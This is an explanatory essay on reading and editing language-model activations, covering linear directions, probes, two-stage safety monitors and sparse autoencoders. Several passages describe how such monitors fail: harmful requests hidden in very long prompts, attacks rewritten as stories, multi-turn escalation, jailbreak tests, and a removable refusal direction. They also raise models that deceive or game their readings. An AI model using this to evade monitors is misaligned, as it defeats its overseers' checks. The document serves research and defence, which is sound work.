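# Reading and editing the activations of language models: the case for safety and factual reliability, and the objections

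## What activations are, and the argument for reading and editing them

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots and AI agents run on such models. Between input and output, a model works only with long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers have developed methods for inferring from these numbers what a model represents at a given moment, and for changing them while the model runs to alter its behavior.

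Some researchers argue that reading and editing activations can make language models safer, easier to control and more truthful. The modest version of this argument is that these methods give developers a useful extra safeguard, while the strong version is that developers can use them to show that a model is safe.

### One prompt, from text to numbers and back

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in a way that much later work on activations has adopted. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token it looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, in a table. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then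 passes through a stack of layers; GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96. Each layer reads the vector, computes a result and adds it to the vector. The running vector at each position in the text is called the residual stream. The stream is a shared memory through which the layers communicate, and it does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

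A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one position in the text to another, while the feed-forward part works on each position separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

Here x is the stream as it enters the layer and x″ is the stream as it leaves. Every step is an addition, so the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one piece of text. Researchers most often take it from the residual stream.

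Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) traces the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" through Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's models. The correct continuation is "8", which requires identifying the animal as a spider and then recalling that spiders have eight legs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. At the first layer, the vector for the last word encodes little more than the word "is" itself. Over the next layers, attention can bring in information from words such as "legs" and "webs". Partway through the layers, the researchers applied the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. "Spider" was on the list. By the last layer, the vector has changed so that the model's output step produces "8" from it.

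The researchers then edited the activations by swapping the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" components at every position, leaving the rest of each vector unchanged. The model's answer changed to "6".

Many prompts are messier than this example. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's post, reports the same kind of swap on 50 two-step prompts. The swap produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and on Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5. In the earlier *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar chain in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from "the state containing Dallas" through Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". But the model also used a shortcut alongside the two-step route, and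 their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Directions

An activation with d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the d numbers. If a property of the text, such as positive sentiment, varies along a direction, a researcher can measure the property by calculating how far along that direction the activation lies. To do this, the researcher multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results, a calculation called a dot product. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a single activation as lying "more or less far along thousands of directions" at once.

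In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that, in the word vectors of an early language model, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". This means there is an approximate direction from male to female, and adding it to "king" gives a vector near "queen". The general claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions is now called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, up from five at the end of 2022. A feature is a direction that a researcher or a tool has matched to one understandable concept.

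Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into a claim about storage and a claim about reading. The storage claim is that an activation h is a weighted sum:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here zᵢ is how strongly the text shows concept i, such as being a question or being about dogs, and aᵢ is the direction along which the model stores that concept. The reading claim is that each concept has a vector bᵢ whose dot product with h is within a small error of zᵢ.

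The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best one to add to strengthen it. Suppose that the storage directions for "cat" and "happy" are not at right angles. Measuring along the storage direction for "cat" would also pick up some of the "happy" score. A researcher could recover the "cat" score exactly by instead measuring along a vector chosen at right angles to "happy".

Nobody designs a model to store concepts as directions, but the architecture gives one reason to expect it. Each part of a layer begins by taking dot products with the residual stream, so a later layer can pick out a concept in a single step if the concept lies along a direction. A more complicated arrangement would take more than one step.

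Another reason is that a model needs far more concepts than its activations have numbers. In a space of many dimensions, a huge number of directions can be almost at right angles to one another, so each concept disturbs the reading of the others only a little, provided that few of them are present in any one text. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k out of m concepts are present at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to read all of them by dot products. For a given k, the number of concepts that fit therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Doubling k, however, quadruples the dimensions in this formula, and a second proof shows that no arrangement can reduce that requirement by much. Researchers call this crowding superposition. It is also why they study directions more than single numbers, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts,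 as Zhang and colleagues explain.

Lee and colleagues collect experiments that found directions for sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, political leaning, refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and many other concepts. An early one shows that the result can depend heavily on how a researcher defines the concept. Nanda and colleagues examined a small model trained only on moves in the board game Othello. Accuracy was 62–75% when they looked for a direction separating black discs from white ones, but reached 99% when they looked for one separating "my" discs from "yours".

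The hypothesis has exceptions and gaps. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in addition problems along a spiral. In the models they tested, Merullo and colleagues found a linear form for the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a company and its chief executive. The linear form tended to appear when the pairs often occurred together in the training text. Mathematical arguments that training favours representing concepts as directions apply only to the last layer, but experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has explained the mismatch. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions can also change across layers and languages.

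Researchers therefore distinguish a weak hypothesis, that some concepts lie along directions, from a strong one, that all of them do. The circles and spirals count against the strong hypothesis. The weak one is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover the concept in a given counterexample. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim is testable only if it specifies a particular model, layer, concept and set of texts.

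### Reading, steering, weight editing and outputs

Reading means using activations to infer what a model represents, without changing them, as in finding "spider" in the middle layers. Steering means editing activations while the model runs, usually by adding or removing a direction, as in swapping "spider" for "ant". In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which shifted its answers towards the bridge. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, which are its stored parameters, so the model returns to its ordinary behaviour when the editing stops.

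Weight editing changes the model's parameters. To get the answer "6" this way, an engineer would have to find and alter the parameters that lead from web-spinning to spiders, and the change would affect every later run. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) treats steering and model editing as separate ways to turn an interpretation into a safety measure.

Output-based methods work from a model's text, without reading or editing its activations. Developers can grade a model's answers to questions, or run a text monitor, a classifier that judges a conversation from its words. They can also train a model on its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. Like weight editing, this changes the weights, but developers don't need to know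 which weights matter or what they represent. A model that produced "8" from a memorised phrase would get the same grade as one that first represented a spider.

### Who makes the case

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) combined reading and steering activations into one research programme, which they named after the paper's title. Much of the existing work on understanding neural networks was bottom-up, and tried to reverse-engineer a network from its neurons and the connections between them. Zou and colleagues proposed to work from the top down, starting with representations of whole concepts across many neurons and setting aside the lower-level mechanisms. They took the contrast from neuroscience, where one school explains thought through circuits of neurons and another through patterns of activity in large populations of neurons.

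Their basic procedure for reading a concept is to write prompts that bring it out, record the activations, and fit a linear model to them, which yields a direction for the concept. A prompt might present a statement and ask how much honesty it contains. For a process such as lying, the researcher writes two versions of each prompt, one that calls for the process and one that does not.

Zou and colleagues applied reading and control to honesty, hallucination, power-seeking, harmful requests, bias and fact editing. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, their method raised a model's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, the best result at the time. The long-term goal of the bottom-up school was to understand networks well enough to make them safer, and Zou and colleagues claimed that "many aspects of this goal can be addressed today", without waiting for a full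 account of how networks work.

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, made a broader case in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability is the study of how models work inside. Amodei starts by observing that developers grow AI systems more than they build them. They set the conditions of training, and mechanisms emerge that nobody designed. He writes that many of the risks people associate with AI are "ultimately consequences of this opacity".

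Developers who cannot see a model's mechanisms cannot predict unintended harmful behaviour well and struggle to rule it out. Deception is the hardest case, because a deceptive model would falsify the outward behaviour that developers can observe. Amodei compares testing a model by conversation to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell you something but is not reliable. Opacity also prolongs the dispute over these risks, since neither side can produce the internal evidence that might settle it.

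The essay argues that developers learn of a new trick for extracting dangerous information from a model only when somebody finds it, and that seeing inside the model might let them block such tricks systematically. Opacity also keeps AI from being used for work where a few mistakes could do great damage, and for decisions that the law requires lenders to explain, such as those on mortgages.

Amodei hopes models can eventually be given a "brain scan", "a checkup that has a high probability of identifying a wide ...". Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In the same essay, Amodei argues that even partial success would be useful, because each advance lets developers diagnose more problems and interpretability is only one of several ways to reduce the risk.

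### Six premises and two conclusions

Neither text sets out a formal argument, but together their reasoning comes to six premises.

1. Activations carry properties that bear on safety and truth, in a form that people can read. Such properties might include whether a statement is false, whether a request is harmful, or whether the situation is a test.
2. The model uses what the reader finds. An activation can contain information that plays no part in the output. Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore separate the formation of a representation, which a classifier on activations can establish, from its use, which takes an intervention such as the spider swap.
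3. Readings reveal what the model's words leave out. Otherwise a text monitor could do the same job with less trouble.
4. Edits change behaviour, including truthfulness, as intended and at acceptable cost. An edit that cured a model of false statements but made it refuse harmless requests might not be worth having.
5. The tools cover enough of what goes on in a model, and they stay informative as models grow stronger and go through further training. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Training is a separate difficulty. If developers reward a model for clean readings, the readings may improve while the behaviour does not. Amodei therefore advises developers to treat interpretability as a hidden exam and to be very hesitant to train on its results.
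6. The benefits exceed the harm from misuse. A researcher who finds the direction behind refusal has found something that an attacker could remove. Amodei places faster interpretability research among measures with "few meaningful downsides", while Lee, Cho and colleagues name defence against attacks that draw on interpretation as an open problem.

The modest conclusion is that reading and editing activations are a useful extra safeguard alongside output tests, text monitors and ordinary training. Either one could support this conclusion without the other. A detector that catches some deception that a text monitor misses is worth running even if steering never works. Steering that reduces false answers would also be useful, even if reading activations revealed nothing beyond the transcript.

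| Premise | For an extra safeguard | For showing that a model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Readable properties | Some properties are enough | Every property that could make the model dangerous |
| 2. The model uses them | Needed for editing, less so for detection | Needed |
| 3. Readings add to the words | Needed for reading | Needed, including where a model conceals something |
| 4. Edits work at acceptable cost | Needed for editing | Needed only where an edit serves as a test |
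| 5. Coverage that lasts | Only for the model and problem at hand | Needed in full |
| 6. Benefits exceed misuse | Needed to justify use | Needed to justify use |

The second premise matters less for detection than for editing. A detector can use any pattern in the activations that reliably accompanies harmful requests, even if the model itself doesn't use that pattern. But editing a pattern has no effect if the model doesn't use it.

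The strong conclusion depends mainly on the fifth premise. A tool that covers only a small part of the model can still give an informative warning, but the absence of a warning is informative only if the tool would have detected any danger present, including dangers nobody thought to look for, in models more capable than the ones on which researchers developed it. A developer who wants to use a clean "brain scan" to justify releasing a model is relying on the absence of a warning.

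## Detecting a known property with probes

The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property chosen in advance. The property might be that a user wants help with a cyberattack, that a conversation could lead to serious harm, or that a statement is true. Researchers fit the probe to activations from texts with the property and texts without it. Google and Anthropic have run probes on live user traffic, largely because probes take little compute.

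### How a probe separates two groups

One version compares averages. Let μ₁ be the average activation for harmful requests and μ₀ the average for harmless ones. The probe's direction w is the difference between them, and m is the midpoint:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

m = (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2

The score of a new activation h is a dot product:

s = w · (h − m)

A positive score means that h lies on the harmful side of the midpoint.

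Suppose that each activation has only two numbers, and that harmful requests average (3, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1). The direction is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new request produces the activation (2.6, 4). Subtracting the midpoint leaves (0.6, 3), and the dot product with (2, 0) is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 3 = 1.2. The score is positive, so the probe flags the request. The activation's second number, 4, is far from the average of either group but had no effect on the score, so the score from a probe like this doesn't show when an activation is unlike the probe's training data.

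Logistic regression fits the direction to individual examples instead of to averages. It converts the score into a probability p that the request is harmful:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The constant b shifts the dividing line. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the total of this loss over all examples:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. A harmful example adds about 0.01 to the total loss if the probe gives it a 0.99 probability of being harmful, and about 4.6 if the probe gives it 0.01, so confident mistakes influence training the most. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used this loss to train probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

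The two methods can disagree. Suppose that in both groups the first and second numbers rise and fall together by the same amount, perhaps because longer requests raise both. The averages are unchanged, but the first number minus the second is now always 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. Logistic regression can learn this pattern and would then classify (2.6, 4) as harmless, because 2.6 − 4 = −1.4, which is closer to 0 than to 2. The difference of averages would still flag it as harmful.

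With either method, an accurate probe leaves open whether the model itself uses the property.

### Layer, tokens and threshold

The researcher must decide which layers and tokens the probe will read. Researchers usually choose a layer by trying many. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, did this with Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta with 80 layers. Accuracy on examples held back from training rose until layer 30 and then declined slowly, and they chose layer 31. Researchers can also join the activations from all layers into one long vector. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried this on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and found that probes reading fewer layers let more attacks through.

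The researcher must also combine the scores of many tokens into one verdict, a step called pooling. If sₜ is the score at token t and the text has T tokens, four common rules are:

- Mean: (s₁ + … + s_T) / T.
- Last token: s_T alone.
- Rolling: the highest average over any short run of consecutive tokens, such as 16.
- Attention: a₁s₁ + … + a_T s_T, where the weights a₁ to a_T add up to 1 and come from a second learned direction.

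Averaging a probe's scores over a whole conversation can give a different classification from using a rolling score. Suppose 20 consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token conversation score 5 and all the others score −1. The mean is −0.88, which counts as harmless, while the rolling score is 5. For the same reason, a rolling probe is more likely to flag a conversation because of a short harmless passage that resembles an attack.

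A probe that judges a response while the model is still writing it is also harder to train, because the labels describe whole exchanges. Two exchanges may share a harmless opening before one turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by averaging scores over 16 tokens and weighting each position in proportion to eᶻ, where z is its averaged score. Positions that the probe rates as clearly harmless then have almost no effect on training, so the probe is barely penalised for rating the opening harmless. It is still penalised heavily if it confidently rates part of a harmless exchange as harmful.

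Finally, the developer has to choose the score above which the system acts. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold with the lowest weighted average of several error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about computer security 2. These weights reflect a policy about whom the system may inconvenience, and a developer can change that policy without retraining anything. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it gave the model's cybersecurity classifiers a larger "safety margin" than those of earlier models, accepting that they would block more harmless requests to catch more harmful ones.

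### Probes against text monitors

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared probes with text monitors on the same responses. They trained four probes, one for each pooling rule above, on layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba. One text monitor was a smaller Qwen model they trained on the same 20,000 labelled exchanges as the probes. The other was Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety monitor with four billion parameters.

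The test used 829 responses that the 32B model gave to harmful requests. Each request came with one of two known jailbreaks, prompts meant to stop a model from refusing. Another language model judged 346 of the responses harmful. The table gives each monitor's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful response above a random safe one. It also gives the shares of harmful and safe responses that each monitor flagged at thresholds meant to flag 1% and 5% of safe responses.

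| Monitor | AUROC | Caught / falsely flagged, 1% target | Caught / falsely flagged, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6% / 3.9% | 98.6% / 19.0% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 73.7% / 2.5% | 95.4% / 10.4% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 92.8% / 6.8% | 96.2% / 12.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 85.5% / 3.9% | 96.8% / 14.5% |
| Trained text monitor | 0.995 | 92.8% / 0.2% | 98.3% / 6.2% |
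| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% / 2.1% | 96.8% / 5.6% |

The best probe ranked 1.8% of pairs wrongly (AUROC 0.982), against about 0.5% for the text monitors (0.995 and 0.996). The difference in false alarms was larger. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of safe responses, the mean probe flagged 19%. With thresholds meant to flag 1%, the rolling probe and the trained text monitor caught the same share of harmful responses, but the probe flagged 6.8% of the safe ones and the text monitor 0.2%.

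Part of the problem was that Guan and colleagues set the thresholds using only 51 safe responses. One false alarm in 51 is already 2%, so they could not have accurately set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. Sample size is probably not the whole explanation, because the text monitors' thresholds were set on the same 51 responses and produced false-alarm rates much closer to the 5% target.

The probes did better in a test of early detection, in which the monitors scored each response again after every 32 characters. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% of harmful responses, typically 3.4% of the way through, and flagged 5.8% of safe ones. The rolling probe caught 91.3%, typically 14.3% of the way through, and flagged 1.7% of safe responses, the lowest rate of any monitor. The trained text monitor caught only 57.5%, although it was nearly the best at judging complete responses. These positions are relative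 to the length of the response, so an alarm at 14% may still come after the first harmful sentence.

The probes' clear advantage is that they need much less computation. The generating model has already computed the activations, and a rolling probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each number in each token's vector. That came to about 4.5 million operations for an average exchange. Running Qwen3Guard, a separate model, over the text took about 3.4 trillion, some 750,000 times as many. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found that linear probes, which also reuse the model's activations, performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

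McKenzie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a vaguer property, whether a conversation is "high-stakes", meaning that what the model says or does could have serious consequences. They trained probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical records and requests to use software tools. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors, and they used about a millionth of the compute. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including lax ones that no operator would use to block users, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at a strict threshold.

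Some of the errors suggest that the probe relied partly on individual words. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". It also missed a request containing the phrase "responsible money laundering".

A detector is useful only if somebody can act on what it flags. Guan and colleagues took Qwen2.5-14B, which they had trained to prefer safe answers, and trained it further on 20,000 harmless examples. This undid most of the safety training. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled under the two jailbreaks, rose from 0.058 to 0.500. They then used the rolling probe to check each finished response and replaced flagged responses with refusals. This lowered the attack success rate to 0.042 but raised refusals of harmless requests from 10.8% to 12.4%.

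The experiment supports monitoring as a backstop when later training weakens a model, but it does not show that probes have an advantage over text monitors. The probe had been trained on the 32B model, so the researchers had to run the 14B model's responses through that larger model to obtain activations, which cancelled the saving in compute. A probe would need little compute if it could read the monitored model's own activations. In a similar test on a 1.5B model, blocking with Qwen3Guard worked at least as well as blocking with the probe. The attackers also did not try to adapt to the monitor.

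### When real traffic differs from the training data

Users of a deployed model write in ways that a probe's training set doesn't cover. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for Gemini mostly on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. In each long prompt, they had hidden a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of computer code. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of these attacks, and an attention probe missed 88%.

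Averaging explains the first failure. If 50 of 900,000 tokens are harmful, they make up one part in 18,000 of the mean. An attention probe can give those tokens extra weight, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of other tokens still add up and can outweigh them. Kramár and colleagues therefore applied attention within windows of ten tokens and kept the highest result. The redesigned probe missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and falsely flagged 1.2% of long harmless ones, though it was trained without any long prompts.

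Taking a maximum can raise false alarms, because a long text offers many chances for one high score. Another design that kept the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks, but it flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts missed only 1.3% of attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much.

Other changes in traffic remained difficult for the redesigned probe. It missed 26% of test conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a text monitor. The probe did better than Flash on a set of known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% to Flash's 8.7%, but worse when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a story, missing 42% to Flash's 21%. Over all the tests, with the same weighting as for the threshold, the probe's error was 2.6% and Flash's was 2.0%, though both figures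 were highly uncertain. The probe's cost was more than 10,000 times lower. These findings informed the probes that Google later deployed in Gemini.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* claims that probes are harder to fool because a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. The results above fit this claim for known jailbreaks but not for rewritten attacks.

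Training a probe on examples from the setting where it will be used can improve it. In McKenzie and colleagues' study of high-stakes conversations, adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target dataset noticeably improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted text monitor. However, the text monitors did not receive the same extra training, so the comparison favours the probes.

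### Rare harms and two-stage monitoring

In the test on Qwen's responses, 42% of the examples were harmful. On a public service the share is likely to be tiny, so a larger proportion of alarms would be false. Suppose that a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and that a probe detects 90% of harmful exchanges with a false positive rate of 1%. The probe catches 90 harmful exchanges but also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

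In general, if a share r of exchanges is harmful, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, the share of alarms that are correct is:

r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

For half the alarms to be correct in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless exchanges. A test with a few hundred safe responses is too small to measure a rate that low.

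Defenders of probes reply that an alarm need not lead to a refusal. A probe that uses little compute can screen every exchange and pass the suspicious ones to a second monitor that uses more. In the example, the second monitor would receive about 10,090 exchanges, or 1% of the traffic. If it recognised 95% of the harmful ones and cleared 99% of the harmless ones, it would flag about 85 harmful exchanges and 100 harmless ones, a far better ratio than the probe achieves alone.

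The calculation depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. If the harmless exchanges that set off the probe also tended to set off the text monitor, many more than 100 false alarms would remain. Some evidence suggests that their mistakes differ. On about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack Claude, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with the text classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two text classifiers did together. This modestly supports the premise that activations provide information beyond the text, although a different training method might also produce different mistakes from the same information.

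The second stage cannot catch harmful exchanges that the probe misses, and in the example the probe misses ten. Operators therefore set the probe's threshold low and tolerate many false alarms at the first stage, because a false alarm there only adds computation.

Anthropic tested such a system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026. A linear probe scored every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a text classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determined whether the system refused. It refused 0.05% of queries, down from 0.38% for Anthropic's first such system. If only 100 in a million queries were harmful, at least 400 of the 500 refusals per million would be mistakes, but they would affect only about one query in 2,500. According to Anthropic, the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

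Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on this system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, which let them get substantially detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. On an earlier two-stage system that used text classifiers for both stages, attackers found five such weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. Cunningham and colleagues have firmer evidence that the probe reduces computation, since the version with a probe needed about an eighth as much.

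Kramár and colleagues instead relied on the probe alone when its score was very high or very low, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the cases in between, about 8% of the total. The combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of uncertainty again overlapped.

All of these systems are built to detect dangers specified in advance. Each new property needs its own labelled examples, and McKenzie and colleagues warn of blind spots wherever developers overlook an important concept. A highly accurate probe for cyberattacks may not detect that a model is deceiving its user.

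## Reading activations without deciding in advance what to look for

A probe's score depends only on the direction learned from its training labels, so a model could act on a motive that nobody had thought to label while every probe's score looked normal. Adding more probes would help only with properties that developers had already listed.

Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. An engineer could have trained a probe for "the user's first language is Russian", but only after guessing that this mattered. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues instead used a tool that describes activations in words. In five transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the model wrote in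 it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected, and later found, training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

Tools for open-ended reading of activations don't need labelled examples. They present an activation as a list of features, the activity of the model's own neurons, or a written description.

### Sparse autoencoders

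A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few features. As *LangFIR* (2026), a paper on steering models between languages, sets out, the autoencoder first computes a strength for every feature in its dictionary:

f = ReLU(Wx + c)

Here x is the activation, W and c are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

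x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The bias b is the same for every text, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its strength at this token. The dictionary has far more features than the activation has numbers, but only a few should be above zero at once. A common training loss is:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty of λ for each unit of feature strength. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct activations accurately by using thousands of features at a time, and people would learn little from the list of active features.

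Suppose that an activation is (3, 3), the bias is zero and every direction has length 1. The autoencoder could use the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), each at strength 3, for a total of 6. A single diagonal feature, (0.71, 0.71), needs a strength of only 4.24. If activations like this are common, training favours the diagonal feature because the penalty on its strength is smaller. The penalty also distorts the result. At λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the diagonal feature has a strength of 3.74, so the rebuilt activation is smaller than the original. Top-K autoencoders have no such penalty. They keep the K largest strengths and set the others to zero.

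Training produces directions, or features, that are numbered but not named. To label a feature, a researcher or a language model reads the passages in which it is strongest and guesses what they have in common. These guesses can mislead. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, collected ten groups of three to five features with similar standard descriptions. In each group, only one feature affected the model's answer to a given prompt when it was reversed. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features seemed to concern blue, but the passages that most strongly activated one of them were not specifically about blue.

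The difference between x and x̂ is the leftover error. Later layers can use this part of the activation, but it doesn't appear in the list of features, so someone who reads only the list can't tell what it contains.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether sparse autoencoders help with practical work. They reasoned that a tool that had really found a model's concepts should at least match simpler methods on some useful task. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and tested on datasets and jailbreaks absent from training. They expected autoencoders to have an advantage there because a probe that reads only a few meaningful features is less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

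The training set had about 4,000 prompts, with four jailbreaks. The 3,850 test prompts included two new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training set. A probe that used about 20 features fitted the training set and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

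Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations, x̂, instead of the originals. It did significantly worse on the new prompts, which suggests that some of the information about harmful intent was in the leftover error. They could not tell why the features fell short. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the successful probe combines many concepts, or it may have one that the autoencoder failed to learn.

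The autoencoder did help the team clean the training data. Its features exposed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets, and the team removed them. This cleaning may have helped the linear probes too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to autoencoders. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results when they looked for such dataset flaws with simpler methods. They also found that probes built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat ordinary ones in difficult conditions. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to practical value.

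Google DeepMind's team deprioritized autoencoder research. By December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems.

The comparison gave probes an advantage because labels exist for harmful intent. Nobody can train a probe for a property that nobody has thought of, and Smith and colleagues still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring mysterious failures. But if an autoencoder's dictionary represents something as important as harmful intent poorly, there is little reason to assume that it covers less familiar dangers well. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), however, argues that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering.

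Another practical obstacle is volume. If 50 features are active at each token, a reply of 500 tokens yields 25,000 feature activations to inspect. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic averaged the model's activations over a whole conversation turn before training the autoencoder, which in this example would reduce the number to inspect to 50. They found that the resulting features captured more of a transcript's high-level character.

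### Superposition and the dispute over neurons

Researchers need a learned dictionary only if the model's own parts are unreadable. The feed-forward part of each layer consists of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, s, from the residual stream and adds that number times a fixed vector, v, back to the stream:

feedforward(x) = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ

This sum resembles the autoencoder's, but it is exact, and it requires no extra training because the vectors are already in the model's weights. It covers only what the feed-forward part adds, not what attention brings in from other positions. In many current models, s is the product of two readings of the stream, one of which acts as a gate. This product can be positive or negative, so a neuron can add its vector or subtract it.

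Interest in neurons faded because many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the leading explanation was superposition. On this account, a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons, so each neuron helps represent several concepts that may be unrelated. If this is right, researchers have to separate the concepts with something like a sparse autoencoder before they can study the network.

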